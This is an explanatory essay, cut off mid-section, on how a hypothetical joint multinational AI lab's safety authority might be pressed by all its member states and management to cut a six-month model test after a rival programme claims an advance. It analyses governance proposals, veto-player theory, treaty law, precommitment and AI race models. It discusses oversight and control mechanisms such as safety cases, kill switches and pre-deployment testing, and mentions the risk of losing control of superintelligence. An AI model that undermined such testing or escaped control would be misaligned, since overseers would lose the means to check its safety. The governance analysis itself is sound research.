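# Unanimous pressure on a joint AI lab's safety authority when a rival programme advances

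## What a joint AI lab's safety authority is and who could press it

A joint AI lab is a laboratory that several states found, fund and govern together to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No such lab exists as of December 2026. Researchers have outlined several since 2023, mostly because they worry that competing companies or governments will rush and build something dangerous, or that a single government will control a technology that gives it power over all the others.

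The safety authority would be the one body within a joint lab whose approval the lab needed before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. The management, meaning the director and senior staff, would run the lab and propose each of these steps. The authority would take its powers from the statute, meaning the lab's founding treaty and the binding rules made under it.

Scholars of regulation worry about capture, in which a regulator serves the wishes of those it regulates or answers to instead of its original purpose. In a joint lab, both the member states and the management could try to capture the safety authority, but each has reasons to block the other. Pressure is harder to resist when a rival programme, an AI effort outside the lab and not bound by its statute, gains ground and all the member states and the management want faster approvals at once. It is an open question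 whether any statute could keep a safety authority from giving way then. The nearest evidence comes from other fields, where wars and epidemics have put similar pressure on safety rules.

### Three designs on paper

The most sweeping design is also the vaguest about who decides. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility with a worldwide legal monopoly on advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but most versions describe a system that can do nearly all the work people do. Signatory states would ban every other training run above a set amount of computing power, make cloud companies block such runs, and keep advanced chips away from states that stayed out. Researchers inside the facility would start with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to stronger ones only after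 proving those safe. If they could not, they would stop building and wait for new evidence.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not name the committee or official who would declare a model safe, and they give no voting rule, so their plan leaves open who could overrule a refusal. The moratorium in the plan would make any rival programme illegal. They leave aside whether states would agree to it, and they concede that unsafe systems would have the advantage in a competitive environment.

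*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, is far more concrete, although Forethought presents it as work in progress that it does not plan to continue. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would have votes according to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, with 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing and the rest for later investors.

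Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this design is meant to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. Those decisions, which need two thirds of the votes, include deploying a model, amending the treaty and releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it). Starting a training run is not among them, so the United States could apparently approve one alone, within a safety policy that the members would have to adopt by two thirds.

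The main proposal requires two thirds of the founding members to also agree to a major decision, so any four of the nine founders can block a release. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that condition. Under the draft, the eight smaller founders hold 15 per cent of the vote between them and can't block anything unless other countries join them. No one can overrule the voters in either version. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent, just enough to pass any major decision, including rewriting the treaty.

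Forethought's proposal assumes that the project will have outside rivals. Countries that refrain from large training runs would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models, while members would shut countries that don't out of AI-related trade. China could join, though not as a founder. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get decisively ahead. The lead is meant to give the project time for caution, and even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable. The plan is sensible, but if the time for caution depends on the lead, the project loses that time as a rival catches up.

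The fullest account of a safety authority comes from a plan for one country. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government directly controls AGI development, and proposes a civilian Board of technical experts to oversee it. An act of Congress would give the Board power to approve or refuse the training of any large model at a new scale of computing, and the use of a trained model for research inside the project. Before each of these steps, and again before post-training or giving a model access to more systems, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that going ahead is safe. The Board could approve the step only by a supermajority vote. If the teams could not make the case, the project would pause. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely, because nobody may know how to write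 a convincing case for a very advanced model before the project is able to train one.

The AGI Board would be stronger than some existing bodies because its decisions would be binding. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a partial model, can make recommendations that the Department of Energy must answer but may decline. Many more people could halt training than could decide to continue it. A worried technician could trigger a short halt and the President could order one immediately, but the Board would make the final decision on whether to resume training after a staff member's halt. Congress could still change the law that created the Board.

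This proposal also assumes a rival, since the United States would probably want the project in order to reach AGI before its adversaries. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that when tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken may tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe, and worry about competitiveness may unintentionally shift the experts' own tolerance for risk. The suggested remedy is to confine the Board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits that no clear line separates the two. Combining all the work in one project would end the race between American companies, but not the race with foreign rivals.

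None of these designs puts a separate approving body inside a lab that several states govern. MAGIC has several member states but no named approving body. In Forethought's plan, the states vote on releases, and in the American plan, the Board answers to one government. A joint lab with a safety authority would need a membership like Forethought's and a body like that Board, which would then have to deal with two sets of powerful people.

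### Capture by a member, capture by the management

In a hypothetical lab of this kind, one of the nine member states pays a third of the budget, and the safety authority has seven experts. That state's defence ministry is impatient for a new model that finds flaws in software, but the authority wants two more months of tests. Without breaking any rule, the state's delegate lets it be known that the treasury is reviewing next year's contribution, and the state nominates former ministry employees when two seats on the authority fall vacant.

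The director may side with the authority when one government wants a model passed early. Passing it would bring complaints from the other eight governments, which would start to doubt that the lab they fund serves them all. The management needs their money and scientists too, so the director has a selfish reason to tell the impatient government that the tests are unfinished and that the statute allows no exception.

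The lab's management can also steer the authority, less openly. The director's staff run the computers, write most of the tests and know the model better than the authority's experts ever will. Suppose the director has promised a launch date, test reports start to arrive as summaries the evening before a vote, and two of the experts hope for jobs at the lab when their terms end. After a few years, the authority would approve almost anything it received, though its members might sincerely believe they were still checking.

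In this case, the authority's likely ally is a cautious member state with little to gain from the launch date and a lot to lose from an accident. That state can send its own specialists, ask for the raw results and withhold its vote on the budget until it receives them. This can work even if neither the director nor the cautious state cares about safety as a principle. It can fail if the director owes the job to the biggest contributor, or if the cautious state trades its objection for something it wants more. Still, an authority under pressure from one side can usually seek help from the other.

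### When everyone asks for six weeks

That help depends on somebody disagreeing, and some political scientists hold that a regulator's freedom comes from disagreement among its overseers. In the case that follows, the overseers all agree.

The same lab has just finished training a new model. The statute requires a six-month test before researchers may use the model in their own work. Testers spend the first two months measuring what the model can do and the other four watching it work on real research tasks, looking for faults that show up slowly. Three weeks into the test, a rival programme announces that its newest system now does most of the programme's research. Nobody outside the programme can check this. Within ten days, all nine members and the director have signed a single request asking the safety authority to cut the test to six weeks, which would leave time for most of the measuring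 but none for watching the model work.

Pressure is unanimous when every member state and the lab's management push the safety authority for faster approval at the same time. Unlike ordinary capture, this pressure doesn't serve a private interest. The signatories make their request openly, they mean it, and they could be right. If the rival is careless and close to using a dangerous system, a slow joint lab might leave the world worse off. The authority's experts read the same news and have families in the same nine countries, so they may be half persuaded before the request arrives.

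Ten signatures are weaker evidence than they look, however, because the signatories are all reacting to one announcement that none of them can verify, rather than reaching ten separate judgements about the new model. If the announcement is true, it changes the consequences of waiting, but it has no bearing on whether the model is safe.

The authority has lost its usual allies. The director who would have resisted one state's demand has signed the letter, and so has the cautious member who would have asked for the raw results. Together, the members can also replace the experts, cut the authority's budget or amend the statute, which none of them can do alone.

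The proposed designs offer little protection against unanimous pressure. In Forethought's project, the founding members' leaders would all have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, which could be unlocked only if two thirds of the founders acted together. These measures guard against one state, especially the United States, seizing the project, but they don't help when all nine agree. In the American plan, many people can stop a training run, but in this case none of them wants to, and the Board's refusal would stand only as long as Congress left the law unchanged. MAGIC depends on having no rival, and Hausenloy and colleagues offer the lab no rule for deciding whether to hurry if one appeared.

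### The rivalry in December 2026

For the United States, the obvious candidate for a rival programme is China's, and vice versa. In September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described fierce competition over the best models, along with mistrust and accusations of AI theft. Days later Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments took some modest steps. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear what kind of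 incident would justify using the channel.

Trump ruled out anything closer almost immediately. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters on 26 September (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026), adding that the country would not be "putting on brakes". By 2 October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), he had also turned down calls for joint safety work, while announcing a voluntary accord with six large American technology companies.

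The two sides moved only a little closer in the autumn. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks. Trump, speaking to the wider summit that day, vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power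 politics*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

A joint lab with both countries as members therefore looks unlikely. If the United States founded one with its allies, the lab would compete with a Chinese programme from its first day, and a lab without the United States would compete with the American companies. The autumn's agreements would not help much with the six-month test either. They provide for warnings about incidents, which do not include a rival's announcement of a major advance, and the safety authority would still have no way to find out whether the rival's claim was true.

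## Why a regulator loses its freedom when all its overseers agree

A regulator has little freedom under a single overseer, which can reverse any decision it dislikes, but may have a lot under several that want different things and have to agree before they can reverse anything. *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott, 1996) models American agencies this way, with the President, Congress and the law all limiting what an agency can do. In such a model, an agency's freedom is the range of decisions that its overseers cannot agree to reverse, even if most of them dislike those decisions.

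Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, applies the idea to whole political systems. A veto player is any person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. If that policy lies between what the different veto players want, every change makes at least one of them worse off, and that player blocks it. If the policy lies to one side of what they all want, they can all gain by moving it, and the change can be large.

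### A six-month test before and after the rival's advance

In a hypothetical joint lab with three member states, the safety authority decides how long to test each new model. The members and the management can overturn its choice only if all four agree. Each of the four prefers test lengths closer to its own ideal. The members want tests of two, five and eight months, the management wants three, and the authority picks six.

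Three of the four members want a shorter test, but the member who wants eight months refuses. The other three refuse to lengthen it. Any length from two to eight months is protected from change in the same way. A nine-month test would be overturned, because all four would prefer eight months. Then a rival programme announces a major advance, and all four members' preferences change.

| | Before the advance | After the advance |
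|---|---|---|
| First member wants | 2 months | 1 month |
| Second member wants | 5 months | 2 months |
| Third member wants | 8 months | 2 months |
| Management wants | 3 months | 1 month |
| Safe lengths if all four must agree to a change | 2 to 8 months | 1 to 2 months |
| Safe lengths if any two members can make a change | 5 months only | 2 months only |

The six-month test is now far outside the safe range. All four would prefer any shorter test, or even no test, because the members who want two months are closer to zero than to six. The result therefore depends on who makes the proposal, and Tsebelis considers the power to propose very important. If the management can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can get the one-month test it wants, although two of the three members would prefer two months.

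The bottom row of the table shows why unanimity normally protects an authority better than majority voting. If any two members could change the rule, they would cut the six-month test to five months even when no rival was advancing. Unanimity prevents that as long as one member wants a long test. After the rival advances, the two voting rules give almost the same result.

The cut is also hard to undo. Suppose the members write the one-month test into the statute, but the rival's claim turns out to be false and they all return to their earlier preferences. The first member, who wants two months, would accept an increase to a little under three but would rather keep one month than return to six. Because changing the statute requires unanimity, that member can block a return to six.

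The management's veto does not give the authority any more freedom, because the management's preferred policy lies between those of the members, so it gains from every change they all favour. Tsebelis says that the others "absorb" a veto player in this position. Adding six member states with views between those of the existing members would make no difference either, because the authority's freedom depends on how far apart its overseers' preferences are, not on how many overseers it has.

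The evidence for the model comes mainly from courts and central banks. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, European governments had to agree unanimously on common legislation and seldom did, so the European Court of Justice could advance integration through rulings that the governments could not agree to reverse. Tsebelis reports that the court's role shrank once most decisions needed only a large majority. The German central bank is a closer parallel. Susanne Lohmann, whose work Tsebelis cites, found that the bank was more independent when opposing parties controlled the two houses of parliament, so its freedom varied with its overseers' wishes while the voting rules stayed the same. Neither case involved a shock that united the overseers within days, so applying the model to unanimous pressure is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

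Other political scientists, including Terry Moe, have argued that divided overseers distrust each other and so write long, detailed laws that leave agencies less freedom. That could well happen in a joint lab. But detailed rules would not protect the authority from unanimous pressure, because overseers who all agree can rewrite them.

### What treaty law allows

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for making, changing and ending treaties, gives a treaty's members almost complete control over it when they all agree. Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, and Articles 54 and 57 let them end or suspend it at any time if they all consent. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the convention as a codification of customary law that already binds states, so largely the same rules should apply to countries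 that never joined it, such as the United States.

Under Article 5 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the Convention gives way to an international organisation's own rules, so a joint lab's statute could require a slower procedure for amendments. But the members could agree to drop that procedure too. Under Article 30, if all the parties to one treaty make a later one on the same subject, the earlier treaty applies only where the two are compatible. Even a unanimity requirement, the strongest voting rule a statute can contain, would not protect the safety authority if a rival programme's advance frightened all the members into agreeing.

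The members might not even need an amendment. Under Article 31, anyone who interprets a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. The International Law Commission drafted the convention, and its commentary in the United Nations conference documents describes such an agreement as an authentic interpretation that must be read as part of the treaty. So nine governments could declare that "six months of testing" includes the months their developers spent testing an earlier version of the model. The commission also cites the International Court of Justice for the principle that a reading against the clear meaning of the words is a revision. A number is therefore safer than a phrase like "adequate testing", but only if somebody challenges the governments' reading.

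### Who could still hold things up

Governments usually have to ratify an amendment, or formally confirm it after completing their domestic procedures, which can take years. According to the i-law database's entry *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil*, the 1962 amendments to that treaty came into force in 1967 and the 1969 amendments in 1978. Such delays would outlast most emergencies, but those amendments needed acceptance from dozens of governments, few of which saw the matter as urgent. States can avoid such delays under the Vienna Convention, which lets them agree to be bound by signature alone or to apply a new text provisionally before it enters into force. The oil treaty also let any government suspend it in wartime by giving notice, and in 1941 the United States suspended a different shipping treaty without waiting for the other parties.

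National parliaments are a more serious obstacle where the law requires their approval and they disagree with their governments, because each is then another veto player. In many countries, however, the government leads the parliamentary majority, so requiring parliament's vote does not add a dissenting view. Governments can also try to bypass whoever objects. In the 1980s President Mitterrand of France refused to sign the decrees of a right-wing government, so the government put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. The members of a joint lab could instead bypass their parliaments by signing a declaration about what the statute means, rather than an amendment that parliaments would have to approve.

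Article 37 makes an exception to the members' control. The parties to a treaty can give a right to a state outside it, and if they intended that right to be irrevocable without the outside state's consent, they cannot revoke it on their own. If the statute gave a neighbouring country such a right to insist on the full six-month test, the lab would still owe that country the test even if all the members and the management agreed to shorten it.

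This arrangement is politically weak because the neighbour may fear the rival just as much as the founders do, or may trade its consent for access to the model. The rival's own government would have the strongest interest in slowing the lab down, but the founders are very unlikely to give it that power. A legal right also doesn't physically stop the lab from going ahead and answering the complaint later.

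Officials may also disagree with their own leaders. A member's national AI safety institute might oppose a request that its prime minister has just signed. Its opposition would have very little legal effect, because under Article 7 heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit a state without special authorisation. But unhappy officials can still ask for more advice, raise legal doubts and brief the opposition. Tsebelis notes that Britain's House of Lords, even without a veto, has killed bills by delaying them until an election. A request to cut a test from six months to six weeks could also be defeated this way, because a three-month delay would use up most of the time it was meant to save.

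### Giving way with every rule intact

An authority can also give way without anyone amending, suspending or reinterpreting anything. *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025) describes two ingredients of presidential power over an agency's policymaking. The president must be able to direct the agency's leaders and staff, and the agency must have a capable, expert team. The members of a joint lab could influence both through appointments and budgets. Overseers need a capable team most when they want an agency to produce something difficult. If they only want it to check less, they have much less reason to keep it capable. An authority that has lost a third of its testers can still refuse a model, but it will have fewer test results to base a refusal on.

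An authority that expects to lose may also give way before anyone votes. In the example above, two months is the longest test it could require after the rival's advance without being overruled, so a prudent authority might announce a two-month test. No member would then have overruled it, and counting formal reversals would make it look fully independent.

The experts may also want a shorter test themselves. The model measures how much freedom an authority has, but that freedom doesn't improve safety if the authority no longer wants to use it. In their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, editors Carpenter and Moss (2014) discuss "cultural capture", James Kwak's term for when regulators come to think like the people they regulate, sometimes without noticing. That usually takes years of contact, but fear of a rival could have a similar effect on a safety authority within a week,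 without anyone at the lab trying to cause it.

### Is it capture?

Carpenter and Moss would probably not call most unanimous pressure capture. In their definition, capture directs regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from it towards a special interest, and that the industry deliberately did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Carpenter and Moss know that requiring intent will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think people diagnose capture far too easily.

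A single open request from nine governments and a director does not meet this standard, because it has happened only once and its purpose is to avoid losing to a rival. The governments are not an industry, but they own the lab, and Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than industry can capture a regulator. They also think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when voters have approved it in elections, and they exclude a general change in opinion unless firms deliberately produced it for their own benefit. The request would look a lot like capture if the director exaggerated the rival's progress to win an early launch, but not if the director honestly believed the announcement, even though the authority might pass the same model on the same day in both cases.

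The public interest is harder to define. Carpenter and Moss mention two ways to measure it, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, and do not choose between them. In the online publication ProMarket, Carpenter also suggests looking at the purposes lawmakers have written into statutes.

By this last measure, it matters a great deal how the members get their way. If they use budgets and appointments to press the authority into accepting six weeks while the statute still requires six months, they defeat the statute's purpose. The argument that they are lawfully changing their policy is much weaker in that case, because the policy has not changed. It is strong when they first amend the statute in public, because the amendment changes the statute's purpose too.

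### Ulysses and the crew

A critic could still object to an open amendment because the members made the rule for exactly this occasion. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him however much he begs. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard picture of self-binding, or precommitment. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) gives the traditional claim in its abstract, that a precommitment is a cold decision that forestalls hot ones later. On this view, the founders of a joint lab correspond to Ulysses before he hears the song, the safety authority to the crew, and the letter with ten signatures to the begging.

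The comparison has a flaw because the members can untie themselves. As Verbeek (2007) explains Elster's definition, people commit themselves when they act now to reduce their later options. A statute that the members can amend whenever they all agree removes no option from them as a group, and only makes one slower and more embarrassing to take. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza on a stronger arrangement, the law of ancient Persia, which even the king could not repeal. Spinoza cites Daniel 6, in which the king regrets a decree, cannot withdraw it and has to send an innocent man to the lions. A safety rule that nobody could change might also do harm if it turned out to be a bad rule.

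Philosophers have long argued about whether founders may bind their successors. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can allow one generation to pre-empt the consent of the next. His answer, as Kis (2009) recounts in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that people cannot decide anything together until they settle on a procedure and stop reopening it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that Ulysses has lost his reason under the Sirens' spell, while a later majority may disagree with the founders in good faith, and nothing makes the founders' opinion the community's real one. He adds that panics are short, so a delaying procedure would deal with them, and that Ulysses's crew had precise orders, whereas judges have to interpret vague principles.

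The first of these objections is even stronger against a joint lab, where every member has changed its mind, not just a majority. The objection about precise orders is weaker, since "test for six months" is about as clear as "don't untie me", though a rule requiring convincing evidence of safety would leave the authority much more to interpret. Delaying amendments is an awkward remedy here, because a wait of several months would have almost the same effect as the six-month rule: the original test would be nearly over before any amendment applied.

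Kis replies to Waldron that self-binding does not require anyone to lose their reason, only that one procedure be more likely than another to produce correct decisions. So the founders need not predict a panic, as long as they believe that approvals made with full test results are right more often than approvals made ten days after an announcement that nobody can check. This seems a better defence of the six-month rule than the story of Ulysses, but the test measures only the danger of the lab's own model, not the danger of letting a careless rival finish first.

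Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with making him doubt that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. Seip remarked that political actors want to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster finds that too stark but closer to the truth than the self-binding view, and notes that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the crew could know which Ulysses to trust. A joint lab's safety authority would be in the crew's position, having to choose between what its nine governments wanted at the founding and what they want now.

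Seip's remark fits the founding of a joint lab fairly well. Each government would accept a slow test largely because the others had to accept it too, and the smaller ones might care most about restraining the largest. If that was the bargain, the members can release one another from it without wronging any member. But people in other countries were not part of the bargain, and a badly tested model could harm them too.

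## When a rival's advance justifies less testing: race models and exercises

A careless rival's model could harm those people too, so a long test that lets the rival win may leave them in more danger. This is the members' best argument for a shorter test, and AI developers already make it about their own competitors.

Whether the argument holds depends on the numbers. Suppose the first programme to build a very powerful system ends the race, so only the winner's system can do harm. With a short test, the joint lab has an 80 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident. The full test lowers the accident risk to 6 per cent, but the delay lowers the chance of winning to 70 per cent. An accident counts as a loss of 100, and a win by the rival as a loss of L.

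| | Lab's own accidents | Rival wins | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | 0.8 × 0.10 × 100 = 8 | 0.2 × L | 8 + 0.2L |
| Full test | 0.7 × 0.06 × 100 = 4.2 | 0.3 × L | 4.2 + 0.3L |

The full test reduces the expected harm from the lab's own accidents by 3.8, but it adds 0.1L because the rival wins more often, where L is the harm from a rival's win. The full test reduces total expected harm only if L is below 38. Members who think a rival's win would be half as bad as an accident should therefore want the short test, even though it makes their own model more dangerous.

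### What a rival's win would cost

The rival's system causes an accident with probability r. If it doesn't, the rival still gains power over everyone else, which the members count as a loss of D. So L = 100r + (1 − r)D.

If the members care only about accidents, D is zero and the full test is the better choice as long as r is below 38 per cent. When r is 50 per cent, the total chance of an accident is 18 per cent after a short test and 19.2 per cent after a full one, so the full test raises total risk. When r is 30 per cent, the chance is 14 per cent after a short test and 13.2 per cent after a full one, so the full test is safer. The rival has to be nearly four times as dangerous as the lab's own undertested model before a short test makes an accident less likely.

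Most governments would also care who won. If D is 20, the break-even point for the rival's accident risk falls to 22.5 per cent. If D is 38 or more, the full test is never worth running, however careful the rival is. Beating the rival is then enough reason for the members to cut the test, and the rival's carelessness is only an additional one.

The result is even more sensitive to how much the delay hurts the lab's chances:

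| Lab's chance of winning after the full test | The full test pays if L is below |
|---|---|
| 78% | 166 |
| 75% | 70 |
| 70% | 38 |
| 60% | 22 |

In the first row, even a rival's win as bad as an accident would not justify cutting the test, while in the last row a fairly mild dislike of the rival would. Nobody can say which row is right, because that depends on how far the rival has got, and governments have badly misjudged rivals' progress before. Nobody outside the rival programme can measure r either, and D is a political judgement on which nine governments may differ. The safety authority could try to estimate the 10 and 6 per cent, but those are partly guesses too, because there is no record of serious accidents to check them against. The members and the authority could therefore agree on every known fact and still disagree about whether to cut the test.

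The calculation also leaves out two things that favour testing. A test can reveal that a model is too dangerous to use at all, which may be worth far more than lowering the average risk by a few percentage points. The rival may also react to what the lab does.

### Racing to the precipice

In race models, both sides can react. The best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can win by being more reckless. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

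Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to a D of 100 in the earlier calculation. The race is decided mainly by skill when μ is large and by risk-taking when μ is small.

In the simplest case, two teams are fully hostile (μ = 1) and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose both have settled on the same safety level s, and one considers cutting its level by one percentage point.

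- Its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which here is just s, so the team gains 0.01 × s.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry one more point of disaster risk. That costs 0.01 × ½.

The benefit and harm of cutting safety balance at s = ½. Each team does better by cutting safety when s is above that level and by adding it when s is below, so both end up accepting a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The general solution is s = μ/(en), with complete safety once μ reaches en.

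Armstrong and colleagues solve two more cases. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) as long as μ is below en − e + 1. If every team knows every capability, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) for μ below e, and a longer formula applies above that. With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
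|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, hostility between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. They therefore recommend building trust and merging teams, which is a good argument for founding a joint lab. They were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a competitor is close behind, has a reason to take more risks.

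When every capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its hostility, e, up to a maximum of 1. A fully hostile leader (e = 1) that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and if its lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety level also falls to 0.1. The members' letter follows the same reasoning, that a smaller lead leaves less room for caution.

### If one side cannot cut corners

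In this model every team is free to lower its safety, but the same equations can also handle a lab that a statute prevents from doing so. In the case of the two hostile teams that know nobody's capability, suppose the statute fixes the joint lab's safety at 1 and the rival knows it. The rival can now win without lowering its own safety as far, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82 instead of 0.5. The rival wins two races in three, but the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. The lab also does better by its own hostile standards, with an expected payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25, because it wins less often but always safely.

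The lab loses this advantage if every team knows exactly how far along the others are. A rival that is 0.3 behind can then choose a safety level just under 0.7 and be certain of beating a lab fixed at 1. The fixed rule still cuts the risk of disaster from 70 to 30 per cent, but the lab always loses. If the lab is 0.6 ahead, the rule raises the risk from 40 to 60 per cent, because the rival has to take more risk to overtake the lab than the lab would have taken if it were free to set its own safety level. The members' fear is therefore justified only in some versions of the race.

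In the ten-signatures case, nobody can verify the rival's announcement, so the version without knowledge seems to fit better. The benefit also depends on the rival believing that the lab's rule will hold, and it has little reason to believe this because nine governments can drop the rule within ten days.

### Later models

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and never see each other act. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Every advance by the leader raises the risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. If another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3 per cent while its rival stood still, and carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the firm would carry on. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too.

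If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. If that news travels slowly enough, the arrangement can collapse, and in some outcomes neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may also suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. When suspicion is moderate, faster news can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

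This is almost the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' warning that knowing how capable a rival is can make a team reckless, though the two models concern different facts. Here, knowing that the rival has stopped lets a firm stop too. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also credits Fudenberg and Koh with finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, so theorists have no general answer on whether secrecy is safer. The joint lab learns from the rival's announcement what the rival claims it can do, but not whether the rival would stop if the lab did.

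Firms may also race when they would be better off if nobody finished. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation and a cautious public entrant can help in some cases, and a joint lab could provide both. But the result also implies that all ten signatories could be acting sensibly, given what the others do, in a race that none of them should want.

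*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a country that races by lowering its safety from 1 to 0.85, which gives it an advantage equal to that 0.15 divided by the technological uncertainty. If two countries are equally matched and the uncertainty is 0.15, racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent. If the uncertainty is 1.5, the chance rises only to 52.5 per cent. Where luck matters more than speed, a country gains little by lowering its safety, and self-interest can favour a moratorium. In the first calculation, the joint lab loses ten points by testing, a figure that could therefore be far too high or too low.

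In other models, cooperation comes from repeated interaction. In *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025), developers hold back because they would lose more later than they would gain by cheating now. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly suggests that risks which build up over time could lead the United States and China to cooperate. Both arguments assume that today's winner can still lose something later. If the members believe that the rival's next system will decide the race permanently, the threat of later punishment will do little to deter them. Young also assumes that audits catch cheating 80 per cent of the time, but nobody has yet run such audits on a secret frontier programme.

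Most of these models have only two players, often identical ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and treats this as a limitation. A joint lab and its rival would differ most in this rate, since the members' complaint is that the rival is less careful. There may also be many rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most could not threaten a well-funded joint lab, but if there is a second serious rival, beating the first may not prevent a careless programme from winning.

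### Does racing defeat its own aim?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a case very like the members' own. In its example, the United States is close to building superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build a superintelligence and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. If the US government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build the superintelligence.

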